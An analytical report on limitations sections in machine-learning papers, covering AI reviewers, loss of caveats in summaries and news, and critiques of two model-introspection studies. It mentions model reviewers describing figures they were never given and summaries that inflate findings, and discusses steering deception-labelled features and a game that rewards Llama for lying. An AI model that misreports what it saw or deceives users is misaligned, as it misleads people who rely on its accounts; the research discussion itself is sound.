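Authors fear that reviewers will give papers lower scores for stating limitations. Conferences tell reviewers not to do this, but there seems to be no experiment that shows whether they do. Such an experiment should give some reviewers a paper with its stated limitations and others the same paper without them. Comparing the scores of different papers would not be enough, because papers that state more limitations may also have more problems.

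Language models now write some reviews, and researchers can easily run this kind of test on them. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference gave every main-track submission an AI-generated review alongside the human ones. It also cites a survey at ICML 2026 in which 22.5% of reviewers barred from using language models said they had used one anyway.

*Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) examined 500 ICLR 2024 submissions with stated limitations and measured how many key points in each review also appeared in the paper's own list. Reviews by GPT-4o overlapped with the list 4.5 times as much as human reviews did, and reviews by three other models also overlapped more than human reviews. In one example, a paper on a training method for language models listed four limitations: reliance on a single main benchmark, no tests on larger models,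 mostly fixed settings and no known reason why the method worked. GPT-4o's review gave all four as weaknesses.

Ye and colleagues interpret the overlap between model reviews and disclosed limitations as a lack of independent judgement that authors could exploit. For example, an author could disclose that a paper lacks an experiment on some data set, run it between the submission deadline and the start of the rebuttal period, and have the answer ready when the reviewer raises the point. Readers would still benefit from the added experiment, whatever the author's motive. But models may have found the same weaknesses without help, and human reviewers may have seen little point in repeating what the authors had conceded. Researchers could distinguish copying from independent detection by deleting the limitations from each paper and checking whether the model still raises them. The study measured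 what reviews mention, so it does not show whether disclosure affects scores.

Later studies fit the idea that language models often mention weaknesses without acting on them. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), human assessors gave some articles low scores for limited significance and weak methods. The models noted limitations in the same areas but used a more positive tone and did not give low scores. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) compared five models with human reviewers on 1,683 papers and found the models good at description and praise but weak at identifying problems. According to *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), model reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given.

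Guo tested how disclosure affects the ratings models give papers by deleting the statements of limitations from 21 ICLR 2027 submissions. The deletions changed the papers' percentile ranks by an average of −1.1 and −1.4 points in two comparisons, and both intervals included zero. Newer Claude models listed honest limitations among a paper's strengths in 50–67% of reviews. On this evidence, these models give disclosure some praise, but it hardly affects their ratings. The sample is small, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

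The wording of the rest of the paper may matter more than the limitations section. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested six model reviewers on 504 ICLR 2026 papers, changing only the words that express doubt or confidence. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the more confident versions significantly higher than the originals. An author who wants to please these two reviewers would therefore do better to cut "may" and "suggests" from the results than to cut the limitations section, though for human readers that would be the worse of the two cuts.

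Results for one model may not hold for its successor. Guo gave the same 183 randomly drawn submissions to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, released about seven months apart, and the newer model rated 52 percentage points fewer of them as acceptable. In another comparison, the newer model listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older model 12. Another language model judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the newer model's points and 87% of the older one's. A reviewer that lists 27 weaknesses depends less on those the authors admit, so the overlap that Ye and colleagues found with GPT-4o may be smaller today. Praise for candour may also partly reflect the reviewer's instructions. The prompt for AI reviewers in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) includes the rule that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations.

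### Applying the results to machine-learning papers

Most people in these experiments were members of the public reading short texts about health, statistics or psychology. Readers of interpretability papers often know the methods, and some could run the missing control themselves. They may judge an obvious omission more harshly than the public would, or be so used to such omissions that they hardly react. The scientists in Fetterman and Sassenberg's study are most like these readers, but they judged imagined colleagues after failed replications rather than reading a paper.

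A numerical range also describes uncertainty about the number itself, while a missing control concerns the quality of the evidence behind the claim, which van der Bles and colleagues call indirect uncertainty and leave to future research. If a paper claims that a probe detects sentiment, the caveat "the probe may be detecting sentence length" gives readers a reason to drop that claim, but "the accuracy is between 86% and 94%" does not.

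Caveats are much more common in machine-learning papers than in the news. Jensen and colleagues note that news about research rarely includes them, so a scientist who volunteers one may seem unusually candid. But every paper at EMNLP 2025 had a limitations section, so having one no longer sets an author apart. Any gain in perceived honesty would have to come from what the section contains.

Several effects that matter to an author in this field therefore remain unmeasured:

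- whether a disclosed missing control makes readers of a machine-learning paper less sure of the claim it affects, and by how much
- whether expert readers think an author who discloses it is more or less competent
- whether human reviewers give the paper a different score
- whether a specific caveat works better than a vague one of the same length

One experiment could test most of these. Researchers would write four versions of the sentiment paper's abstract: one without a caveat, one with "there may be confounds", one that names sentence length, and one that reports that the probe passed a test on matched sentences. Readers would rate the team's honesty and competence, then estimate the probability that the probe detects sentiment. In the earlier worked example, that probability should be 82% if the control succeeded and 50% if nobody ran it. Comparing readers' estimates with these figures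 could show whether they adjust by the right amount as well as in the right direction.

A study needs about 64 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 390 to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Recruiting that many experts for a survey would be hard, but conferences already have them as reviewers. ICLR 2027 received 125,031 initial reviews, by Guo's count, and ICLR 2025 offered AI feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. A conference could likewise choose some reviewers at random and hide the limitations section from them until they submit a first score.

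### Small admissions and large claims

If admitting flaws makes authors look honest, they can admit harmless ones to gain credit for claims that the evidence does not support. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) describes this as hedging, in which authors present minor weaknesses and avoid deeper flaws to reduce the risk of rejection. *BAGELS* (2025) gives indirect evidence that authors' lists of limitations are incomplete. Language models produced a wider range of limitations when they were given reviewers' comments as well as the authors' stated limitations. However, a list may also be incomplete because authors overlooked problems.

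Some of the experiments suggest that the tactic could work on the public. Altenmüller and colleagues also varied whether their fictional psychologist planned to adopt research reforms. Readers trusted him more if he did, but it made no significant difference whether he promised "some" reforms or "many". A vague promise of future work might increase trust in the same way. Research by Reich and Maglio, described in Yale Alumni Magazine, found that people who review products online seem more credible when they mention a past purchasing mistake, provided it involved a similar product. An author who lists small flaws in the same paper would meet that condition. But none of these experiments placed a small admission next to an exaggerated claim, so it is unknown how well the tactic works on readers of research.

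The best reply to this objection is that readers can check a specific caveat, and a tactical author takes a risk by including one. Bayes' rule also applies to the odds that an author is candid rather than tactical. A caveat multiplies those odds by the share of candid authors who would write it, divided by the share of tactical authors who would.

Suppose 90% of candid authors and 90% of tactical ones write that their results may not generalise. The ratio of the two percentages is 1, so readers can't use the sentence to tell which type wrote it. Now suppose 60% of candid authors would disclose that a fifteen-word cut-off predicts the labels as well as their probe does, but only 15% of tactical ones would, because the disclosure gives readers a reason to doubt the main result. The ratio is now 4, so a reader who began with even odds should move to 4 to 1 that the author is candid. These percentages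 are invented, but the ratio will be higher the more a caveat weakens the author's main claim.

Anyone with the data can also check the figure by counting the words, which they couldn't do with a caveat like "there may be confounds", so the author gains little by understating the problem.

Checking works less well against omissions. The team could truthfully write that it tested only film reviews, give full details and never mention sentence length. Every stated caveat would pass a check, but the reader still wouldn't know about the problem with sentence length. Readers who give the team credit for candour should therefore apply it only to the claims that the caveats put at risk. Admitting that the study covers only film reviews is no reason to believe that the probe detects sentiment in them.

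## How caveats are lost in summaries, news and citations

Many people learn of a finding without opening the paper, through an announcement, a news story, a chatbot's summary or a sentence in somebody else's introduction, any of which can leave out caveats. Lindsey's concept-injection study is a useful example because three of its caveats are easy to look for: Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials at the best settings, the ability is unreliable, and the experiments do not directly demonstrate metacognitive representation, in which the network registers its own state before reporting it.

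### One finding in the abstract, the announcement and the news

In the abstract of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey calls the ability unreliable but gives no success rate. Anthropic's announcement of 29 October 2025, *Signs of introspection in large language models*, includes both the success rate and the caveat that the ability is unreliable. So does Brodsky's article for an IBM newsletter, *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*. The shortest version is a one-sentence summary, probably written by a language model, which appears above the abstract on the paper's page on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and lists papers.

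| Text | Success rate | Unreliability | Metacognition not directly shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey's abstract | Missing | "highly unreliable and context-dependent" | Missing |
| Anthropic's announcement | "about 20% of the time" | "highly unreliable and limited in scope" | Missing, though Anthropic says the mechanism is unknown |
| IBM article | "About one in five times" | "far from reliable" | Missing |
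| One-sentence summary | Missing | "limited but measurable ability" | Missing |

"Limited" is a poor substitute for "highly unreliable" because an ability can be limited to a few tasks and still work every time on those. Opus 4.1 failed about four times in five even at its best settings.

The third caveat is missing from all four texts. In the announcement, Anthropic treats an accurate report of a private internal state as enough to show that a model can introspect, and refers readers to the paper for the nuances. That test omits metacognition, the last of Lindsey's four criteria. Anthropic repeats his argument for metacognition, that noticing an injection takes a step beyond repeating the injected word, but leaves out his statement that this evidence is indirect.

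Anthropic's announcement also weakened another caveat. Lindsey writes in his introduction that it is unclear how the results translate to more natural conditions. But Anthropic writes that the result of one experiment, in which a model disowns a word that researchers inserted into its response, "suggests that the model uses similar introspective mechanisms in natural conditions".

News outlets often kept the 20% figure and the caveat about unreliability. VentureBeat put the figure in a subheading, and The Decoder's *According to Anthropic, language models can perceive some of their own internal states* has "highly unreliable" in its opening sentence. The technology site Dataconomy covered the study twice in eight days, and both articles quote Lindsey's remark that "failures of introspection remain the norm". That remark is in the paper's introduction but not in the announcement, so a caveat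 can reach the news without being in the abstract or the press material. It probably helped that the remark is short and blunt and makes sense by itself, whereas the caveat about metacognition makes sense only to someone who has read the definition it belongs to.

Distorted headlines can make a result look weaker as well as stronger, as two from Dataconomy about Lindsey's study show. On 4 November the site published *Anthropic study reveals AIs can't reliably explain their own thoughts* (Gülen, 2025), and on 11 November it published *Anthropic study finds AI has limited self-awareness of its own thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025). The first headline goes beyond the main experiment, which tested whether models notice planted concepts, not whether they can explain their reasoning. The second uses "self-awareness", although Lindsey states that he does not address whether AI systems have human-like self-awareness.

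### Repeating a term without its definition

Lindsey's paper uses "introspective awareness" as a technical term defined by four criteria. Someone who repeats the term without the criteria has written nothing false, but readers will give the words their ordinary meaning. They also will not understand the caveat about the fourth criterion, because they do not know it exists.

Qualifying words are also easy to drop. Lindsey attributes "some functional introspective awareness" to models in his abstract, but his title omits both "some" and "functional". Brodsky reports experts' warnings that detecting an internal change does not make a system self-aware, and quotes an IBM researcher who says that awareness here means only that the model "can sense a discrepancy". Yet later in the article, Brodsky writes that in the study "self-awareness was triggered by deliberate interference".

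Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise define what they test for functionally, by what a model can do. But they argue that passing a functional test does not show that a model has a dedicated capacity to inspect its own internal states, as terms such as "introspective awareness" suggest. They point out that a model also uses its internal states to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and nobody takes this as introspection about sentiment.

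Defining shorthand in a paper doesn't help people who see only the title or a citation. It is still fair to defend Lindsey's paper by saying that every field uses shorthand and that he defined his carefully.

Researchers also lose caveats when they cite each other. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026, retitled April version) states in its abstract: "Recent work has shown that AI models can introspect." The introduction refers only to "growing evidence", and the section on prior work says the ability "has been contested", so people who read only the abstract see the strongest of the three versions.

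"AI models can introspect" is a generic, a general statement without a qualifier such as "some" or "20%". The evidence behind it concerns particular models that succeed in some trials, but a reader could take the sentence to describe AI models in general. Language models may be especially prone to accept generics. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that these models rated generics and other scientific conclusions higher than laypeople and experts did, which might help explain why they use so many generics in their own summaries.

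Singh and colleagues cite more cautiously, writing that Lederman and Mahowald "argue that injection detection is content-agnostic". They name the task instead of the disputed ability and use "argue" instead of "show", without making the sentence longer.

### Summaries by language models

The main study of how language models summarise research is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They then checked whether each text contained a broad conclusion of one of three types:

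- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which suggests that it holds beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to act

A trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

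Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also tried a prompt that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a broad conclusion, and shows how many of their summaries contained one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
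|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Across all models, asking for accuracy raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Asking for accuracy therefore does not guarantee it, but the interval is wide and the result comes from one wording of the request, so it does not show that every such request has this effect.

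Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they drew broad conclusions, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend these models for summarising science. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions for 40 of the 100 abstracts, twice as many as the originals did (p = 0.064). This result is too uncertain to establish a bias in that model or to rule one out.

The comparison with people used 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts were writing for other experts, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with press officers or journalists.

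In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee describe this result as "nearly five times more likely", which is itself an overstatement because it treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, the odds would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 2.08, which is a probability of about 68%, or a little over twice as likely.

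According to Utrecht University's announcement, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study measured whether conclusions were broader than the original's, not whether they were wrong, and the 73% figure comes from one model with one of the three prompts.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with models released in 2026. In the closest follow-up, *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models, some of them newer, to rewrite single sentences. They measured changes in certainty, such as "may cause" becoming "causes", rather than changes in breadth. Depending on the model, the expressed certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of cases when the models paraphrased 397 scientific findings, and in 44% to 75% when they rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times*. These figures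 include changes in both directions, but most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Two models often dropped the hedges and adopted the style of science journalism, with phrases like "Researchers have" and verbs like "discovered".

The language model GPT-5.4-mini rated the changes in certainty. Its ratings matched the human raters' consensus better than the average single rater's did, but the human raters agreed only weakly with each other, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

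Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own paraphrases. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. For sentences from radiology reports, the change accumulated over several rounds. One Claude 4.5 model had made 20% of these sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five.

The two studies disagree about remedies. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word, and recommend that setting. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which picks words the same way, consistently increased distortion, and that some prompt instructions reduced distortion but did not eliminate it. Both could be right, since they measured different outcomes on different tasks, but for now no setting is a dependable fix.

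### Overstatement in the abstract itself

A summary sometimes overstates a finding because the abstract did. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open-weight OpenAI model rate how strongly about 14,000 articles claimed their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. The claim was weakest in the discussion in six of eight journals, the exceptions being those in the humanities and social sciences. A chatbot that can read only the abstract because the full text is paywalled would therefore tend to be too confident in the findings. The study used one model and articles from one publisher, and did not compare the model's ratings with human ones.

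Abstracts in machine learning have also become less hedged. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into wide use. The timing is consistent with language models removing hedges when authors use them to edit, but other changes in the field during those years could also have caused the drop.

Medical researchers call misleading presentation of trial results "spin". Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* that it is most common in the conclusions. In a 2014 randomised trial by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, clinicians read abstracts of cancer trials either with spin or rewritten without it. Those who read the versions with spin rated the treatments as more beneficial, so professional training evidently does not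 fully protect readers against an overstated abstract. There seems to be no similar trial with readers of machine-learning papers.

### Sentences that are safe to quote

An author cannot control what others write, but can make the caveat hard to remove. Lindsey's abstract has the claim in one sentence and "highly unreliable" in the next, so anyone can quote the first without the second. The limit is safer inside the claim:

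"At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported and correctly named about 20% of injected concepts."

Here the number is part of what the model reported, so omitting it leaves a gap in the sentence. The sentence also names the model and uses the past tense, which makes it harder to turn into "AI models can introspect". The caveat about metacognition still needs its own sentence in the abstract, worded so that readers can understand it without knowing the four criteria.

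To choose a term, the author can imagine the simplest system that would pass the test and ask whether the term would still fit. The simple threshold rule that Singh and colleagues describe might pass the yes-or-no part of Lindsey's experiment, and it would be accurate to call that rule "injection detection" but not "introspective awareness." The author can still discuss introspection in the paper as one possible explanation. The plainer term may attract fewer readers, but those readers will have a better idea of what the experiment tested.

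No experiment has shown that these changes help keep caveats from being lost, and one paper's history is weak evidence. Before publishing, authors can test an abstract by asking several chatbots for a one-sentence summary and a short news item based on it, then checking whether each includes the number, the name of the model and the main caveat. If most of the summaries leave one out, the author can move it closer to the claim and try again. A press release needs the same check, since it may be all that a journalist reads.

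## Judging whether a paper's account of its limits is honest

Readers can compare the claims in a paper's title and abstract with what its experiments support, given all their gaps, including any the authors don't acknowledge. They cannot see what the researchers knew or why they left something out. The claims can be too strong even in a paper with a long limitations section, and careful researchers can overstate them by mistake.

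### A procedure for readers

1. From the title and abstract alone, the reader writes down each main claim as a sentence that could be false, with the models and the number of trials it seems to cover.
2. The reader goes through the methods and results but skips the limitations section, and lists the threats to each claim. For a positive result, these are other causes that would produce it. For a null result, they are reasons why the study might have missed a real effect.
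3. The reader searches the whole paper for each threat, including captions and appendices, and marks it as tested, admitted or missing.
4. For each threat that the authors did not test, the reader asks which claim would fall if the threat were real.
5. The reader returns to the title and abstract and checks whether their wording allows for those threats.

The reader's own list comes first because somebody else's list narrows the search, as Smith and colleagues found with authors.

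### A null result about eight models

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026), a preprint, tests eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered a model's activations while it processed a benchmark question, then asked the model whether its computation had changed, and ran sham trials for comparison. In the abstract, he reports over 78,000 measurements, an AUROC of about 0.5007, and an equivalence test that puts any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. He writes that the results show "the inability of current open-weight models to introspect".

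AUROC here measures how well the answers separate altered trials from sham trials. If the score is just yes or no, it simplifies to

AUROC = 0.5 + (yes rate in altered trials − yes rate in sham trials) / 2

An AUROC of 0.5007 means that yes answers were 0.14 percentage points more common after an intervention, which is about 16 extra yes answers across 11,216 pairs of trials. A model that always gives the same answer, whether yes or no, scores exactly 0.5.

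A reader's list of threats to this null result might look like this:

| Threat | What Ferrara did about it |
|---|---|
| The scoring cannot register a correct report | Tested it with a model trained to report interventions |
| The intervention leaves nothing in the activations to report | Tested this in two of the eight models |
| The question is worded so that models don't report what they register | Reported no comparison of wordings |
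| There are too few trials per model | Obtained 10 to 94 usable pairs per model in the eight-model comparison |
| Unreadable answers distort the comparison | Scored them in two ways, with different results |

Ferrara also admits that two of his controls were weak. One was an impact-matched perturbation, a random change adjusted until it disturbs the output as much as the intervention does. He matched the impact only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Mistral-7B-Instruct the random change disturbed the output about 40% more than the intervention, and in the other six models he matched only the size of the change. The other control was an observer that saw only the visible text and had to guess whether anyone had intervened. Ferrara specified three observers and used the weakest, an unaltered copy of the same model.

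The paper discloses both gaps in its review of earlier work and again where it describes the controls. But its limitations section mentions neither, and its abstract lists both controls, without qualification, among the conditions "an answer has to beat".

These gaps would be serious if a model had succeeded, because its success might reflect general damage or clues in the text. They matter less here because a model that can't tell altered trials from sham trials has already failed, and making the other two tests harder would not change that. Ferrara makes this argument himself about the observer. The strength of the null result depends mainly on whether the study would have detected a model that could do the task.

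One of two checks on the scoring method used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra training on 400 random directions in activation space. On 100 new directions, the model reported every intervention, and it gave no false positives in 100 sham trials, so the scoring does register correct reports. The check used only one kind of intervention, a strong one that replaced activations near the start of the prompt with a random direction, so it is weaker evidence that the method would catch reports of subtler changes.

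Second, he trained linear probes to tell altered activations from unaltered ones. On 48 held-out examples, the probe was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 75% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. When he retrained each probe 200 times on shuffled labels, it never did as well. Probes on later layers made no errors. So in these two models, the activations contained information that was missing from the yes-or-no answers.

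Ferrara writes in the abstract that all the information needed is "in the models", but he ran probes on only two of the eight. For five of the other six, his only evidence is 252 pairs of trials. A rule in his appendix treats a null result as uninformative about a model's ability to report if the probe finds no trace of the intervention. Without a probe, readers cannot tell whether that rule applies.

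The results for GLM-4-9B, one of the five models, give a specific reason for doubt. It answered that its computation had changed in 4 of 88 sham trials and 6 of 90 altered ones, which is no real difference. But it gave the same answer in 38% of the trials with a random perturbation, which also altered its computation. By the formula above, those trials give an AUROC of about 0.67 against the sham trials. Ferrara interprets the pattern as a response to disturbance in general, not to the particular thing he altered. That may be right, but yes-bias could also explain the pattern, since he reports no unrelated questions as a control. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with his statement that no model did better than chance when asked whether its computation had been altered.

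The unmatched control matters here because nobody knows how strongly each change disturbed GLM-4-9B. The targeted interventions may have been too weak for the model to report.

### The tight bound and the constant answer

The 0.15-point bound comes from 11,216 pairs, all from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, not from eight models or 78,000 measurements. Ferrara's figures imply that in these trials Qwen answered yes about 2–3% of the time and Mistral about 95%.

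Answers that hardly vary make a bound tighter. If the answers had been independent and evenly split between yes and no, the same number of pairs would have given a bound of about 0.6 points. The narrow bound is good evidence that these two models answer this question nearly the same way whether or not anyone intervenes, but weaker evidence about what they could report if someone asked differently. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that adding a document to the prompt made a large difference for another Qwen model. Ferrara makes a similar point about results where a model's answer never changes, writing that a zero-width interval records "an absence of variation rather than a precisely estimated zero".

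The bound also depends on how Ferrara scored unreadable answers, which were more common after an intervention. He dropped these trials from the main analysis. When he kept them and counted them as no evidence of a change, the estimate moved by about 32 times its original size and became negative. The new estimate converts to an AUROC of roughly 0.48, two points below chance. Ferrara argues that this strengthens his conclusion, and it does strengthen the claim that the models cannot detect interventions. But an equivalence bound has to hold in both directions, and two points is more than ten times the stated limit. He reports the shift in full, yet in the same part of the paper he calls the effect "unequivocally bounded".

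The confidence ratings are a bigger problem for the headline. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a readable answer in 190 altered and sham trials and said every time that nothing had changed. But it also had to state its confidence, which averaged 0.62 in altered trials and 0.86 in sham trials. Ferrara's definition of AUROC allows either a yes-or-no answer or a stated probability as the score. If he had used this model's stated confidence, its AUROC would have been 0.647 instead of 0.500.

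The claim that "none answered better than chance" is true only of the yes-or-no answers, and the bound does not cover the confidence ratings. To his credit, Ferrara puts the 0.647 in the abstract and also acknowledges that he picked the largest of eight estimates. His 95% interval, 0.572 to 0.723, treats every reply as independent, although the replies come from only 24 benchmark questions. If all replies to the same question under the same condition were identical, the interval would reach down to about 0.5. Low confidence also does not establish introspection, because a disturbed model might be less confident about everything. Asking it to rate its confidence in an unrelated answer would test that.

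An abstract that accounted for these points could read: "We altered the activations of eight open-weight models and asked whether anything had changed. They answered yes about as often in sham trials as in intervention trials. In the two models we tested most, the yes rates for the two kinds of trial differed by 0.14 percentage points, but one model almost always answered no and the other almost always answered yes. One of these two models was less confident after an intervention."

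### A positive result about reports of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted models to focus on their own focusing and keep feeding their output back into their input. After the model replied, they asked it what "the direct subjective experience" was, if anything. Another language model judged whether the answer reported an experience. The researchers ran 50 trials per condition on seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

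| What the model did first | Reports of experience, six models | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on its own focusing | 66–100% | 100% |
| Wrote about the history of Rome | 0% | 82% |
| Generated ideas about consciousness | 0–2% | 22% |
| Nothing | 0% | 100% |

Berg and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with sparse-autoencoder features whose labels mention deception or roleplay, and asked the model whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed several of these features together and in 16% when they amplified them. If the claims of experience were roleplay, amplifying the features should have made those claims more common. They suggest that models may instead be roleplaying when they deny having experiences.

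The paper's controls address several alternative explanations. The condition about consciousness shows that the topic alone does not produce the reports. Five paraphrases of the prompt gave similar results. Suppressing the features did not make the model produce more violent, toxic or sexual text, which counts against the idea that suppression simply undoes safety training.

Berg and colleagues also admit two serious confounds. Models might be imitating human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay, in which case the deception features would not reveal it. Developers also train these models to deny being conscious, and steering might weaken that training in particular. The paper says settling this would require base models, which have not had such training. If either confound is real, the models still produce the reports, but the evidence no longer suggests that the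 reports are honest.

A reader who made a list beforehand would find other threats that the limitations section leaves out. The self-referential prompt tells the model to carry on "without diverting into abstract, third-person explanations". A standard denial such as "As an AI language model, I do not have direct subjective experience" is close to what the prompt forbids. None of the control prompts contains this ban. All five paraphrases of the self-referential prompt do, so testing them cannot reveal the ban's effect. The missing control is a prompt with the same ban but a different object, such as the sound of rain. If models reported experiences after that prompt too, self-reference would not be the cause.

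The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. With no prompt beforehand, the judge scored Claude 4 Opus as reporting an experience in every trial, but both sample replies Berg and colleagues print for this condition express doubt. One begins by saying the model "cannot identify a clear subjective experience". Either the samples are unrepresentative or the judge counted uncertain replies as reports. Berg and colleagues say the judge was consistent across runs, but that does not show its scores were correct.

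In another of their results, they treat related observations as independent. They asked models to describe their state in five adjectives and found that the descriptions were more alike after the self-referential prompt (average similarity 0.657, compared with 0.628 after writing about Rome). They tested this difference on 9,591 pairs of descriptions, but 139 descriptions are enough to make that many pairs, so the tiny p-value greatly overstates the evidence.

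In their steering experiment, Berg and colleagues do not report a control in which they steered unrelated features equally strongly. General disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the results, because suppression and amplification had opposite effects, but this control would show how unusual those effects are. The control matters more now than it did in 2025. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features did about as well as trained sparse autoencoders on several standard evaluations, including causal editing.

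The features may also stand for something other than deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), published a month before Berg and colleagues' paper, describes steering the same Llama model while it played a game that rewards lying about which side it is on. One of the features had the label "tactical deception and misdirection methods", as did one that Berg and colleagues used. Turning it up or down did not stop the model from lying. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), amplifying deception features in a small Qwen model made 21% of honest answers deceptive but also made 50% of deceptive answers honest. Suppressing them removed the deception every time. Results from one model may not carry over to another, but these show that amplifying a feature labeled as deception does not reliably increase deception.

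Berg and colleagues' best evidence for the features' labels comes from a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama answered 44% of the questions truthfully when they suppressed the features and 20% when they amplified them. They later write that suppression increased accuracy, but they give no figure for the unsteered model, so amplification may have lowered accuracy while suppression had no effect.

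A commenter on the LessWrong essay *claude and performative uncertainty* raises another criticism, quoting a paper on small language models whose authors suggest that the steering may have made the model believe it is sentient rather than stopping it from lying. Berg and colleagues' own controls fit this explanation at least as well as theirs. When they suppressed the features without the self-referential prompt, Llama claimed no experiences in any of the 20 trials of each control condition. If its denials were lies, suppressing deception should have reduced them there too. Berg and colleagues treat the result as evidence that the effect is specific to self-reference. They could reply that without the prompt there is no experience to report, so the denials are true. The data do not show which account is right.

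Berg and colleagues clearly go beyond their evidence when, after describing reports from GPT, Claude and Gemini, they write in the abstract that "these reports are mechanistically gated" by the features. They steered only Llama, which was not among the seven models. AE Studio, the company where they work, names Llama in its online account of the experiment, so the abstract could have done the same. The difference matters in the LessWrong essay, whose author states that nobody has steered Claude in this way, then assumes the result would carry over and uses it to argue that Claude's professed uncertainty about its own experience is feigned.

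The title also refers to "self-referential processing", whereas the experiments show the effect of a prompt. Berg and colleagues concede in the limitations section that the prompt may not create the kind of processing that theories of consciousness describe. A title such as "Models report experience when told to focus on their own focus" would be true regardless of how the open questions are answered.

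### Confessing without changing the claim

One complaint about limitations sections is that researchers admit a weakness, reviewers excuse it because it was admitted, and the claim stays as it was.

Both papers partly support the complaint. Berg and colleagues admit that models may be imitating human writing without representing the imitation as roleplay. On the next page they warn that training models to suppress these self-reports would teach them that describing "genuine internal states" is an error. Ferrara writes that his result "does not license a claim that the model lacks all introspective access", but he puts this caveat in an appendix and announces an inability to introspect in the abstract.

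Almost every objection to either paper here rests on something its authors chose to print, such as Ferrara's second way of scoring unreadable answers or the zeros in Berg and colleagues' control conditions. Without those details, readers would have had less reason to doubt the claims and no way to check them. If readers treat disclosure as worthless whenever authors overstate their results in the abstract, authors will learn to disclose less. It is fairer to use what they disclose and hold them to what it implies.

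One simple way to check whether a paper's stated limitations affected its claims is to imagine deleting the limitations section and see whether any other sentence would then look too cautious. If a limitation did affect the claims, the rest of the paper will contain qualifications, such as "in two models" in the abstract or "may" in the conclusion. If no sentence looks too cautious, the limitations had no effect on the claims.

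*BAGELS*, by Ibrahim Al Azher and colleagues, cites a 2007 study by John Ioannidis which found that only 17% of articles in leading journals mentioned limitations, and 1% did so in the abstract. Nearly all papers at the main language-processing conferences now have a limitations section, so it is more useful to check whether the abstract takes the limitations into account than whether the paper states any.

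### What automated limitation finders can add

After finishing the second step, a reader can ask a language model for threats missing from the list. Researchers have built tools for this, such as LimGen (2024), which uses a chain of language-model steps to summarise a paper and refine a list of possible limitations. According to Al Azher and colleagues, LimGen and similar systems relied on limitations that authors had stated, so they miss the kinds that authors tend to leave out.

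Al Azher and colleagues therefore added peer reviews. Their data set covers 6,932 papers from NeurIPS, 5,739 from ACL and 1,000 from the biology and medicine journal PeerJ, with public reviews for 2,802 of the NeurIPS papers. A language model extracted an average of 8 limitations per paper from the authors' text and 10 from the reviews. These averages don't show how many limitations the authors omitted, because the two lists may overlap and reviewers also complain about things like unclear writing. But comparing the lists for a single paper shows which weaknesses only the reviewers named. Readers can do this by hand for many conference papers, since the reviews are public on OpenReview.

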